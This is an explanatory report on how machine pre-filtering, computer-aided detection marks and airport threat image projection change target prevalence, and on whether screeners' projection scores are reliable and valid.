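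## How does machine filtering change the prevalence that a reviewer sees?

When software selects the images that an analyst searches, targets are usually more common in those images than in the raw imagery, and the experiments so far suggest that the analyst will then miss a smaller share of them. But the software also discards some targets, and it can make others rarer in the images that analysts search.

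### What a filter does to prevalence

Take a pre-filter that sorts images into a pile for human review and a pile that nobody looks at. Write p for the prevalence before filtering, s for the filter's hit rate and f for its false alarm rate. As shares of all the images, the review pile then holds sp images with a target and f(1 − p) without one. The prevalence in the review pile is therefore

p′ = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

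The other pile holds the targets that the filter missed, (1 − s)p, and the empty images that it correctly rejected, (1 − f)(1 − p). Its prevalence is

p″ = (1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

The first formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × s/f

A filter multiplies the odds of a target by s/f, its hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. Since s can't exceed 1, the false alarm rate matters most when targets are rare. Raising s from 0.95 to 1 improves the odds by only 5%, while halving f doubles them. To raise the prevalence of guns from one in 314,000 bags to 1%, software with a hit rate of 95% could flag no more than about one in 3,300 harmless bags.

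### Two filters with nearly the same result

Suppose a collection of satellite images is divided into 1,000,000 small tiles, of which 100 contain a target. A loose filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, while a strict one has rates of 70% and 0.01%. For the reviewers, the table uses hit rates from the 2005 tool search, in which volunteers found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence and 93% at 50% prevalence. The table's counts are long-run averages, so they include fractions of a target.

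| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles passed to reviewers | 20,093 | 170 |
| Targets among them | 95 | 70 |
| Prevalence for reviewers | 0.47% | 41% |
| Assumed human hit rate | 70% | 93% |
| Targets lost at the filter | 5 | 30 |
| Targets lost by reviewers | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Targets found | 66.5 | 65.1 |

Reviewers find almost the same number of targets with either filter, although the loose one passes 25 more. Someone who had tested the reviewers on a set in which half the images contained targets would expect a hit rate of 93% with either filter, and so 88 targets found with the loose one. An organisation that loosened its filter after an embarrassing miss might therefore find very few extra targets, while giving its reviewers 118 times as many tiles to read.

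A setting between the two does slightly better. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that the 2005 volunteers missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence. If the same software can run at a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 0.08%, which is roughly on the curve that joins the other two settings, it passes 882 tiles at 9.3% prevalence. At a 16% miss rate, reviewers would find 69 of the 82 targets in those tiles. On these numbers, the filter setting greatly changes how many tiles reviewers have to read but barely changes how many targets they find.

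Targets that a reviewer overlooks are easier to recover than those the filter discards, because they are still in the review pile, where a second reader might find them. If the second reader's errors were independent of the first's, a second reading would bring the total found to 86 with the loose filter but only 70 with the strict one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two readers' errors overlap. To recover the targets that the strict filter discarded, someone would have to search nearly a million tiles.

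The calculation assumes that human and machine errors are independent, so that reviewers are as good at finding the targets the filter passes as they are at finding targets in general. This is unlikely to be true, because small, blurred or half-hidden objects are difficult for both. If reviewers and software miss the same targets, the targets the filter passes are easier than average, and reviewers will do better than the table predicts. Suppose that 70 of the 100 targets are easy and the strict filter passes exactly those. If reviewers with a 93% hit rate overall find 99% of easy targets and 79% of hard ones, they would find 69 of the 70 rather than 65. But the filter would remove all 30 hard targets, which is serious if they are hard to see because somebody hid them.

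The table also assumes that the empty tiles that pass the filter are as easy to reject as ordinary ones, which errs in the opposite direction. The strict filter passes only one empty tile in 10,000, presumably those the software scores as most like targets, and many will look like targets to a person too. Suppose that a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5 on ordinary tiles, but only 1.5 when the empty tiles are lookalikes. Even at high prevalence, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would then miss 23% of targets instead of 11%, and so find about 54 of the 70 that pass instead of 63.

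The human hit rates are also only illustrative, since they come from volunteers who received feedback after every trial. People who watched the road-hazard clips without such feedback missed barely more hazards when hazards were rare. If prevalence affects imagery analysts that weakly, they would find clearly more targets with the loose filter than with the strict one.

The prevalence a reviewer sees also depends on how many targets the area contains. If the million tiles held 10 targets instead of 100, prevalence would fall from 41% to 6.5% after the strict filter, and from 0.47% to 0.05% after the loose one. Reviewers could start to miss more targets because an area had fewer of them, even if the software hadn't changed.

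### When filtering makes targets rarer

Any filter that works better than chance lowers the prevalence in the images it discards, which matters if an organisation asks someone to check them. The raw tiles in the example contain one target in 10,000. The strict filter's discards contain one in about 33,000, and the loose filter's discards contain one in about 196,000. The fewer targets the software misses, the harder they are for a person to find. A checker who looked at 10,000 tiles from the loose filter's discards would have about a one-in-20 chance of being shown even one target.

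Targets can also become rarer for reviewers if software handles the obvious ones itself. Suppose it reports a share a of the targets and clears a share b of the empty images, both without human review. The odds that a remaining image holds a target are the original odds multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). If the software reports 60% of the targets and clears 50% of the empty images, the reviewers' workload roughly halves, but those odds fall by a fifth. The remaining targets will probably be less obvious too. Reviewers benefit from higher prevalence only if b is larger than a.

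A third possibility is that software makes one kind of target common and leaves another as rare as before. Suppose that the 100 targets are 90 trucks and 10 missile launchers, and that the loose filter recognises trucks but passes a launcher no more often than an empty tile. About 85 trucks reach the reviewers, along with an average of 0.2 launchers, or one for every five such collections. Launchers therefore fall from one in ten of the targets in the raw tiles to about one in 430 of those that reach reviewers.

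The filter causes most of the missed launchers in this example, but the reviewer is also more likely to miss the few that reach the review pile, just as people in the mixed-target experiments were more likely to miss the rarest kinds. An overall prevalence figure for the pile would hide this problem, so an organisation would need to calculate prevalence separately for each kind of target.

### When software marks images instead of removing them

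Experiments on prevalence and software have mostly used aids that mark suspicious places but don't remove any images. Radiologists call this computer-aided detection, or CAD. Target prevalence differs between marked and unmarked images, and people can learn to treat the two groups differently.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted an image of a cancerous mass into real mammograms and asked volunteers without medical training to look for it. Twenty-four people searched without an aid, and another 24 had a red box meant to mark the cancer. Both groups searched at 50% and 2% prevalence, received no feedback and could correct hasty answers.

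At 2% prevalence, each person in the second group judged 5,000 images over five sessions, including 100 with a cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of those, was in the wrong place in 20 and was absent from 20. It also appeared on 1,170 of the 4,900 images without a cancer. The experimenters told people that the box would probably mark any cancer but could be wrong or missing.

| | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 2% prevalence |
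|---|---|---|
| Group without the aid | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Group with the aid, box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Group with the aid, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Group with the aid, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

A correct box roughly halved the share of rare cancers that people missed. But when the software left a cancer unmarked, people missed it two and a half times as often as people without the software. Averaged over all 100 cancers in the proportions above, the group with the aid missed 11.5%, slightly more than the group without it. At the miss rates in the table, the software would have to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly for the two groups to miss the same share. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the group with the aid judged five times as many images at low prevalence.

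Kunar and colleagues interpret the misses on unmarked images as over-reliance on the aid. Some of this reliance was reasonable, because the prevalence in unmarked images was only about a quarter of the overall prevalence. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 held a cancer (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (0.53%). According to the formula for the best criterion, an observer with the average unaided person's ability should miss about 17% of cancers at this lower prevalence, instead of 10%. People actually missed 26%, so the lower prevalence could account for roughly half of the increase.

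Early quitting may explain much of the rest. People with the aid averaged 0.67 seconds to answer "no" to an unmarked image without a cancer, against 0.93 seconds for people who never saw boxes. They also raised more false alarms on unmarked images (2.0% against 0.2%), whereas a stricter criterion would have reduced false alarms. Both differences are consistent with people giving these images too little attention. Practice over 5,000 trials could also have made them faster.

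The results changed when people had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. Without boxes, volunteers missed 8.5% of cancers when half of the images contained a mass, and 20.0% when 4% did (2% with a cancer and 2% with a benign mass). A new group that worked with boxes showed no detectable effect of prevalence. At low prevalence, this group missed 3.0% of cancers that were boxed correctly, 24.4% of those with the box in the wrong place and 16.3% of those without a box. Overall, they missed about 10%.

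Most of the reduction in misses with boxes seems to come from people saying "yes" far more often. Without boxes, people called 13% of the images without a mass positive at low prevalence. With boxes, they called 47% of the boxed images without a mass and 32% of the unboxed ones positive, and no screening programme could recall a third of healthy women. The overall rates give a d′ for cancers of about 2.0 without boxes and 1.6 with them.

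Showing the software's marks later might stop people from relying on them during their own search. In Kunar's later study, volunteers searched mammograms at 10% prevalence. In one experiment, the software's boxes either appeared with the image or were available on request after a first answer. When people had to ask for the boxes, they missed more cancers (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). They asked on only 34% of trials, and not detectably more often when a cancer was present. Many also rushed, and the analysis left out 14% of responses, mostly because they were too fast or too slow.

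In a second experiment, everyone answered first and then saw the software's marks on every trial. People missed fewer targets than when the marks were shown from the start, with no increase in false alarms. But people who know that software will check their work may search less thoroughly. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image before seeing the marks than they did when there was no software.

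Letter searches have given similar results. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) found that software marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, and that this effect was larger when targets were rare. An interactive aid, where people clicked on a location to see the software's assessment, did not have this effect. But the study compared each aid with having no aid, so its results do not directly show which aid was better.

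### What the software tells the reviewer

The wording of the software's advice can matter even when the underlying prevalence stays the same. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with text beside the mammogram. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 volunteers judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of those 30 and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 270. In two experiments, only flagged images had a message. In the other two, unflagged images also had one, saying that a cancer was absent or not likely.

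Prevalence among the unflagged images was 10 in 190, or 5.3%, in all four experiments. A blank space and the words "Cancer Absent" therefore gave the same information to anyone who had worked out how often the software was right. But people missed more cancers when every image was labeled, with no detectable change in false alarms. The overall miss rate was lowest when the software labeled suspicious images "Cancer Present" and left the rest blank.

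This is good evidence that reliance on software isn't only a response to prevalence, since prevalence was constant. The study doesn't show that any of the messages helped, because it had no group without them. When the software wrote "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, people missed a larger share of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for this.

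Software can also show its level of confidence instead of a verdict. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) proposed making each part of a satellite or medical image more or less conspicuous according to the software's confidence that it contains a target. In their first test, 25 people looked for ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. Even highlighting from a weak simulated classifier (d′ = 0.75) cut the median time to find eight of the ten from 11.4 to 10.7 seconds. Kneusel and Mozer advise caution about this comparison because they tried several measures. Every display also contained ten targets, so the test can't show whether graded highlighting would keep people searching when there is usually nothing to find.

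These experiments are only a rough guide to how a filter would affect imagery analysts. Kunar's participants were volunteers without medical training, and prevalence never went below 2%. The software's false alarms were boxes in random places, whereas real software marks things that resemble a target. Participants also always saw the unmarked images. A true pre-filter would remove those images, so reviewers could neither neglect them nor find a target the filter had missed.

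Results from clinics have been mixed. Kneusel and Mozer cite a large study of practising radiologists in which computer-aided detection did not improve the accuracy of mammography on any measure. According to a grant summary listed by Grantome, newer AI tools have also helped less in use than theory predicts, and Wolfe proposes to test whether low prevalence is part of the reason. However, Patterson and Kunar cite more recent work in which AI that read mammograms independently, as a second reader, did at least as well as a second human. In that arrangement, the radiologist can form an opinion without first seeing the software's.

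### Detection software in current use

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, buys automated detection from Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. The company says that software identifies and classifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in satellite images of sites around the world, and that it must deliver the results within hours of taking the image (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). The order is part of a programme called Luno A, and ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection* reports that the company's contract under that programme is worth $290 million over five years, for unclassified work.

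The product behind the service, Site Sentry, can monitor hundreds of places at once, count the objects at each, and flag trends and anomalies, according to Oxford (2026) in *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*. If analysts mostly look at the sites it flags, it acts as a pre-filter.

To calculate the prevalence those analysts see, we would need to know the software's hit and false alarm rates for each kind of object, how often the events that matter actually occur, and whether anyone examines the unflagged sites. Neither Taylor nor Oxford gives any of this information. A second company, Enabled Intelligence, works on validating the models, so somebody has presumably measured their error rates.

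The better-known Maven Smart System is even harder to describe as a single filter. The Pentagon's AI chief estimates that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In a system with so many uses, one analyst may see a stream rich in targets while another sees only what remains after filtering.

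A service that reports counts creates another difficulty because a missed object can look like a real change. Suppose 20 aircraft are at an airbase and software detects each with a probability of 95%. If its errors are independent from one day to the next, the count will average 19 and typically vary by about one, even if no aircraft moves. An analyst who saw only the counts could not tell the arrival of one more aircraft from ordinary error. Setting the software to flag smaller changes would send the analyst more false alarms, which would lower the prevalence of real changes among the sites to be checked.

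## How does threat image projection work?

Threat image projection (TIP) makes targets more common by adding fictional threats to the X-ray images that airport screeners inspect, whereas a pre-filter does so by removing empty images.

### One fictional gun, from start to finish

*Threat image projection system*, a US patent application from 1998, describes the main steps. The screener logs in with an ID number and a passcode. The monitor displays the screener's name so a supervisor can check that the right person is at the machine, and the software stores every response under that name.

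A security manager sets how often fictional threats should appear and how much randomness to allow. The software counts the bags as they enter and schedules the threats by that count. If it scheduled them by time, screeners would see a fictional threat every few bags in a quiet hour and only one in a great many bags in a busy one.

When a bag is due for a threat, the software picks one from its image library. The manager also controls the mix of threats. In the patent's example, 30% are bombs, 20% guns, 10% knives, 10% hazardous materials, and 30% images of complete bags with a threat already inside.

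Suppose the software picks a gun. It first checks that the gun fits in the bag, because a large gun in a small handbag would reveal the test. If the gun is too big, the software cancels the projection. Part of the gun may already have flashed up on the screen, so the software displays a message to inform the screener that it cancelled a test.

If the gun fits, the software blends it into the image. An X-ray image shows how much radiation gets through each point of the bag. If the bag alone lets through 40% at some point and the gun alone 10%, the two together let through about 4%. A realistic projection therefore multiplies the two values, which leaves the bag's contents faintly visible through thin parts of the gun. But multiplying doesn't move the contents of a full bag aside, so the gun may seem to pass straight through a laptop. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*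 (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images at one airport to contain artefacts and look unrealistic.

The screener gets no warning and has a limited time, such as six seconds, to press a "threat" button. Pressing it in time counts as a hit, and otherwise the result is a miss. In the patent's procedure, the screener doesn't have to point to the inserted gun, so someone who presses the button because of an odd-looking radio scores a hit without having noticed the gun.

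A message then appears, whether or not the screener pressed the button. After a hit, the screener still has to decide about the real bag, so screeners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied had to inspect the image again without the fictional item. If they pressed the button when the software had added nothing, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. After a miss, the American systems installed around 2000 stopped the conveyor belt and told the screener to search the bag, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*.

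Screeners get no message when they clear a bag to which the software has added nothing, even if the bag contains a real gun. The lack of a message therefore shows only that they haven't missed a fictional threat.

Finally, the software stores the result. The machine in the patent shows a reminder if nobody has downloaded the data for 30 days, and a more urgent one after 60. Its memory holds only three months of results, so after 90 days it stops scanning bags until somebody downloads them.

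### Projected items and whole-bag images

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the main European rules, allows two types of image. A "fictional threat image" shows only the threat, and the software projects it into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A "combined threat image" is a complete, pre-recorded X-ray of a bag with a threat inside, which appears between the images of passengers' bags.

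Projected items suit an ordinary checkpoint, where the screener sits next to the machine, because the image matches a real bag on the belt. But their difficulty varies by chance, since the same knife may land in a nearly empty bag or on top of a tangle of cables.

With whole-bag images, someone can check each picture in advance and discard any that look wrong or are too easy or too hard. But a screener who can see the belt would notice that the bag on the screen doesn't exist, so the regulation allows whole-bag images only where screeners can't see the bags. This is easy to arrange for hold baggage, and for cabin baggage if screeners work in a room away from the checkpoint, which Buser describes as an emerging technology. A whole bag may also be easier to remember than a single item that appears in a new bag each time. The regulation requires a library large enough that a screener should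 not see the same whole-bag image twice within 12 months, but it has no such rule for projected items.

With whole-bag images, the software can also insert bags known to be harmless and so measure the false alarm rate. The contents of passengers' bags aren't known, so when a screener stops one to which the software has added nothing, the bag may be harmless or may contain a real penknife. The patent's software counts these stops as false alarms anyway, treating every unaltered bag as harmless. The airport data in Buser and colleagues' study contained only hits and misses on projected items, which aren't enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c).

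### Almost every threat is fictional

Airports typically project fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues, and the airport they studied did so for 2.9%. At that rate, a screener would see about 9,100 fictional threats for every real gun, if real guns were as common as American screeners find them (one in 314,000 bags). That gun rate leaves out other real threats and the guns that screeners miss. But even if real threats were 100 times as common as that, they would make up only about 1% of all the threats on the screen, so the manager who sets the insertion rate in practice also sets how often screeners see a threat.

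The library's make-up also determines how often each kind of threat appears. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. One library showed about 250 items from four angles each. The table is based on the library for the machines that took two views of each bag, and assumes the software picked every image equally often.

| Kind of threat | Images in the library | Bags with a fictional threat of this kind |
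|---|---|---|
| Improvised bombs | about 650 | one in 53 |
| Guns | about 150 | one in 230 |
| Knives | about 150 | one in 230 |
| Other | 52 | one in 670 |

Fictional guns would appear about 1,400 times as often as real ones do at American checkpoints, but only a quarter as often as fictional bombs. People miss a larger share of the rarer kinds of target even when targets overall are common, so the mix of threats in the library may matter as well as how often threats are inserted.

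Over four years, the airport's 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million fictional threats. This is an average of about 410 per screener per year, which at an insertion rate of 2.9% implies roughly 14,000 bags. (Full-time screeners probably saw more bags than this, since some of the 728 are unlikely to have worked there for all four years.)

Inserting fake weapons into X-ray images doesn't make passengers any more likely to carry real ones. When the fake gun disappears and the screener searches the bag again, the screener is still looking for a very rare target.

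### From the first machines to the current rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw American airport security, began installing TIP at large airports around 2000. One of its scientific advisers told Route Fifty that the idea was about a decade old, but PCs had only recently become powerful enough. The FAA planned to have 1,200 systems at 454 airports by the end of 2002. It required each system to have at least 350 threat images, and one supplier reported a library of nearly 2,400.

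Airports could already test screeners by sending someone through with a hidden weapon. According to the patent, screeners would come to recognise a regular tester and watch more carefully whenever that person appeared. Using many testers would cost more, especially if an airport wanted enough tests to measure each screener's performance. The FAA also hoped to use TIP results to set performance standards, but delays in installing the machines held this up.

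TSA took over screening after the September 2001 attacks. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found large gaps in TSA's use of TIP. Between 2009 and 2012, software problems on new X-ray machines led TSA to switch TIP off for long periods at some airports. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results. According to GAO's follow-up, TSA issued a new directive and handbook in October 2016 and began pressing airports for missing data.

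GAO reports that, under the policy at the time, each airport's federal security director had to check the results monthly, and officers who found less than a target percentage of the fictional threats had to take remedial training. The target percentage is secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2004) makes screeners' test scores, the threat images and descriptions of the images secret too. GAO left TIP results out of its public report because they were sensitive and incomplete, so the report doesn't show how well American screeners do.

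In Europe, much more of the procedure is public. The UK kept the European Commission's regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, and it was still in force in August 2026. The UK text of January 2023 has these requirements for TIP:

- Threats must appear in varying positions, with no advance sign that one is coming.
- The screener must get a message after finding or missing a fictional threat, after responding when there was none, and after a failed projection that was visible.
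- The message must not cover the bag, and it stays until the screener clears it.
- Each screener must log in under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to keep individual results for at least 12 months.
- The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and the library up to date.

These equipment rules leave the insertion rate adjustable and set no pass mark. Buser and colleagues report that the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and that some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

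The EU continues to amend its own version of the regulation. One amendment, published in the EU's law database EUR-Lex, postpones an October 2025 deadline for explosive-trace equipment. The airline association ERA's *EU adopts new aviation security Regulation* reports stricter training and certification for people who operate X-ray and explosive-detection equipment, with some of the certification rules applying from January 2026. The EU and UK wording may therefore diverge.

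In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the approved image library. The defence company QinetiQ manages the items used to make the images, reviews new libraries, and sends the government and the aviation regulator a monthly analysis of airports' results, as described in its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

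### Newer scanners and automatic detection

Many newer scanners use computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray views from many directions into a three-dimensional image. If the screener can turn the image, a fictional gun has to look right from every side, and it is harder to hide that the gun passes through a laptop. According to the patent, its method would need only minor changes for CT. But in 2017 the manufacturer Smiths Heimann filed a separate patent on projecting objects into CT images, so adapting the method may have taken more work.

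Automatic detection creates a different problem. Explosive-detection machines raise an alarm if they detect explosives, if something blocks the view, or if a bag is too dense to analyse. Both the European and the American rules cover TIP on such machines, but a fictional bomb contains nothing for the machine to detect. If it appears without an alarm, it may be harder to find than a real one, because screeners learn to rely on alarms. The volunteers who searched mammograms with software, for example, missed many more cancers when the software left them unmarked. If the fictional bomb appears with an alarm, the test mostly measures whether the screener accepts the alarm. Either option could be right, depending on whether the airport worries more about bombs the machine misses or alarms the screener overrules. The European equipment rules require "realistic and relevant projection" but don't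 specify which option to use.

The machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection, so their results may not apply to those that do.

### Three purposes that can conflict

Airports use TIP to make threats more common, to give screeners feedback, and to measure how well each screener performs. A setting that serves one of these purposes may undermine another.

Feedback can distort the measurement, because screeners learn an answer from every message. At the airport above, an average screener would see any particular image about once in five years, but would see each item from one angle or another about once a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, so most of the library stayed the same. Screeners might therefore learn to recognise particular items, and their scores would rise even if they were no better at finding unfamiliar weapons.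 But an airport can't remove the messages, because staff would then search bags for guns that aren't there.

A score based only on hits also gives screeners a reason to press the button more often. A screener with a d′ of 2.5 and no bias finds 89% of threats and has a false alarm rate of 11%. If this screener lowers c to −0.5, the hit rate rises to 96%, but the false alarm rate roughly doubles, to 23%. An airport that worries about reluctant screeners may welcome some of this shift. But the higher score is misleading as a measure of skill, because d′ hasn't changed, and the extra false alarms mean many more bag searches.

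Keeping the test difficult also makes scores harder to compare over time. TSA told GAO that it might replace an image that nearly everyone finds with a harder one, and reassess images that people often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. Replacing easy images helps TSA compare screeners, because an image that everyone finds can't be used to tell good screeners from poor ones. But if the library becomes harder, scores will fall even if the screeners are as good as before.

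The agencies also disagree about how the data can be used. In 2017, TSA told GAO that TIP was an effective way to keep screeners vigilant, but that its results couldn't help to design training because the threats are inserted into bags at random. QinetiQ, which sells software for analysing TIP results, sorts them by threat type to identify what screeners need to practise. Random insertion is a weak reason to reject this approach, because differences in how hard the bags are to search average out over thousands of insertions. TSA's claim about vigilance needs more support, since GAO's account of the analysis mentions no comparison between screeners working with and without TIP.

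## Do scores on inserted threats show who would catch a real one?

Some airports retrain, reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP score, the share of fictional threats they find. Luck affects the score, because screeners get different threats in different bags. Psychologists call a score reliable if a person would get about the same result on a different set of images. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as a knack for noticing that an image looks fake. A TIP score is valid only if screeners who score higher also find more real weapons.

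In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested both properties using about 1.2 million responses collected over four years at the European airport described above.

### How many images does a fair score need?

Suppose each screener has a true hit rate, which would emerge over an endless run of images, and an observed score that differs from it by chance. Reliability is the share of the variation between observed scores that comes from true differences between people:

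reliability = variance of true hit rates / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 1 means that luck plays no part, and 0 means that scores differ only by luck.

Nobody can observe a true hit rate, so Buser and colleagues used the split-half method. They put each screener's responses in time order, paired neighbouring responses, and randomly assigned one of each pair to each half. This gave both halves the same mix of early and late responses, so gradual improvement with practice couldn't make them differ. They then calculated every screener's hit rate in each half and correlated the two across screeners. If scores were mostly luck, a screener's result in one half would be a poor guide to the other. They repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021)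 compares four ways of splitting data, which differ in how much influences such as practice can distort the result.

Each half contains only half of the images, so the correlation is lower than the reliability of the full score. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a score has a reliability of r₁, a score from k times as many images has a reliability of

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

If 50 images give a reliability of 0.5, then 100 give 0.67 and 200 give 0.8. Reliability rises because good and bad luck average out over more images, while the true differences between people stay the same.

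The formula was designed for standardised tests, whereas TIP puts every threat in a different bag. But the formula's predictions closely matched the correlations that Buser and colleagues found with 5 to 50 images in each half. They then used the formula to calculate how many images each screener would need in half a year. The figures in brackets are the share of screeners who saw fewer.

| | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
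|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Eighth half-year | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

These are extrapolations from halves of ten images each, so the larger numbers are less certain.

Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but that a score with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By that standard, most screeners at this airport saw too few images in the last half-year for anyone to send them for retraining on the basis of their score. (Part of the reason was that more of them were working part-time in other areas or on scanners outside the study.)

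Checking scores more often makes the problem worse, because each score is based on fewer images. Under the TSA policy that GAO described, managers checked results monthly. Screeners at the European airport saw an average of 345 fictional threats per half-year, or about 58 a month. Given the average figures in the table, a score from 58 images has a reliability of about 0.52, so nearly half of the variation between monthly scores would be due to luck.

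The effect on an individual can be large. A screener with a true hit rate of 90% who sees 58 fictional threat images a month has a 12% chance of scoring below a hypothetical pass mark of 85% in any one month, and a 79% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the airport instead scored six months of images together, the chance would be well under 1% at each check. American screeners may see more or fewer fictional threats, but any airport that judges people monthly needs to know how many images each score includes.

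### Why reliability fell as scores rose

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years because the average hit rate rose. As more screeners approached a perfect score, there was less room for their scores to differ. About 100 images were usually enough in the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%.

A rough calculation shows how much the differences between screeners may have shrunk. With illustrative average hit rates of 85% in the first half-year and 91% in the last, the reliabilities imply that the standard deviation of true hit rates fell from about 5.6 percentage points to 3.2. Chance variation fell too, because people who find nearly everything have fairly steady scores. Each score therefore estimated a screener's hit rate more precisely, but the scores became less useful for telling good screeners from better ones.

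Buser and colleagues could not determine why hit rates rose. Screeners may have improved through training and experience, or learned to recognise the fictional threats in the library. The researchers recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

In an earlier study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found a similar pattern when they compared hit rates on odd and even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. Hofer and Schwaninger didn't correct for splitting the data, but the Spearman–Brown formula raises the cabin figure only to about 0.5.

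The cabin screeners already found nearly all the images, while the hold screeners had a harder library. Hofer and Schwaninger also suggested that the cabin scores were less reliable because projected threats varied more in difficulty than the hold system's pre-recorded bags.

But if images come up at random, the score of a screener who finds 90% of them on average varies by chance just as much whether the images are all equally difficult or some are easy and others nearly impossible. Varied difficulty makes scores less reliable only when almost everyone finds, or almost everyone misses, many of the images, because those images don't separate one screener from another.

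### Comparing TIP scores with covert tests

Buser and colleagues checked validity using covert tests, in which the airport recruited people to carry prohibited items through its checkpoints. They analysed nearly 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners, excluding those in which the item was on the tester's body. They compared each result with the screener's TIP score from the half-year before and after the test.

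Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher TIP scores did better. The odds of passing were 1.46 times as high for each additional standard deviation in TIP score, after adjusting for item type, test difficulty, checkpoint and X-ray machine. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 1.72.

At the average pass rate, a ratio of 1.46 means that a screener one standard deviation above the TIP average would find about 85% of the items, while a screener one standard deviation below it would find 72%. The lower-scoring screener would miss nearly twice as many. Given the confidence interval above, the gap could be anywhere from about seven to 18 percentage points.

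These TIP scores came from an average of about 1,070 responses per screener. A score from 100 images would depend more on luck, and the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the ratio would fall to about 1.4. The study also isn't a pure test of prediction, because some of the TIP responses came after the covert test. Staff discussed each result with the screener, who may have searched more carefully afterwards.

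The difficulty of the test mattered far more than the screener's TIP score. According to the statistical model, a screener with an average score at one checkpoint would find a gun in 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the hardest. The true differences may be smaller, because the airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty of each test after learning the result, and may have been inclined to call a test hard if the screener had missed the gun.

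American results are less clear. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) compared TIP scores with covert test results. Buser and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.31 in one analysis and that a second data set showed none, so Mitroff and colleagues considered the validity of TIP unclear. The study also gave TSA officers a tablet test of 72 simulated X-ray images, derived from the Airport Scanner game. Officers who did well on it were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

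A 2017 poster on the work by Mitroff and colleagues discloses that two of the three researchers, Mitroff and Sharpe, co-owned a company that aimed to predict and assess aviation security performance. A weak or absent correlation wouldn't be surprising even if TIP scores were perfectly valid, because covert tests are a poor measure of any one person. Screeners at the European airport had about 2.5 tests each. If their true pass rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, even a perfect measure of those rates would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with the results of so few tests. If the American officers had similarly few tests, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence against TIP.

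### Do screeners find the threat or the flaw in the image?

A screener could earn a high TIP score by spotting images that look artificial, which would not help them find a real bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, therefore had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 TIP images from 14 machines at a European airport. At least 12 people rated each image, and the researchers adjusted the results because they had included extra images that screeners had missed at work.

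The ratings showed two common flaws. In 17% of images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, like a tilted bomb among neatly packed items. At least one of these flaws appeared in 24% of images. Screeners also judged that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. In total, 34% of images had at least one of the three problems.

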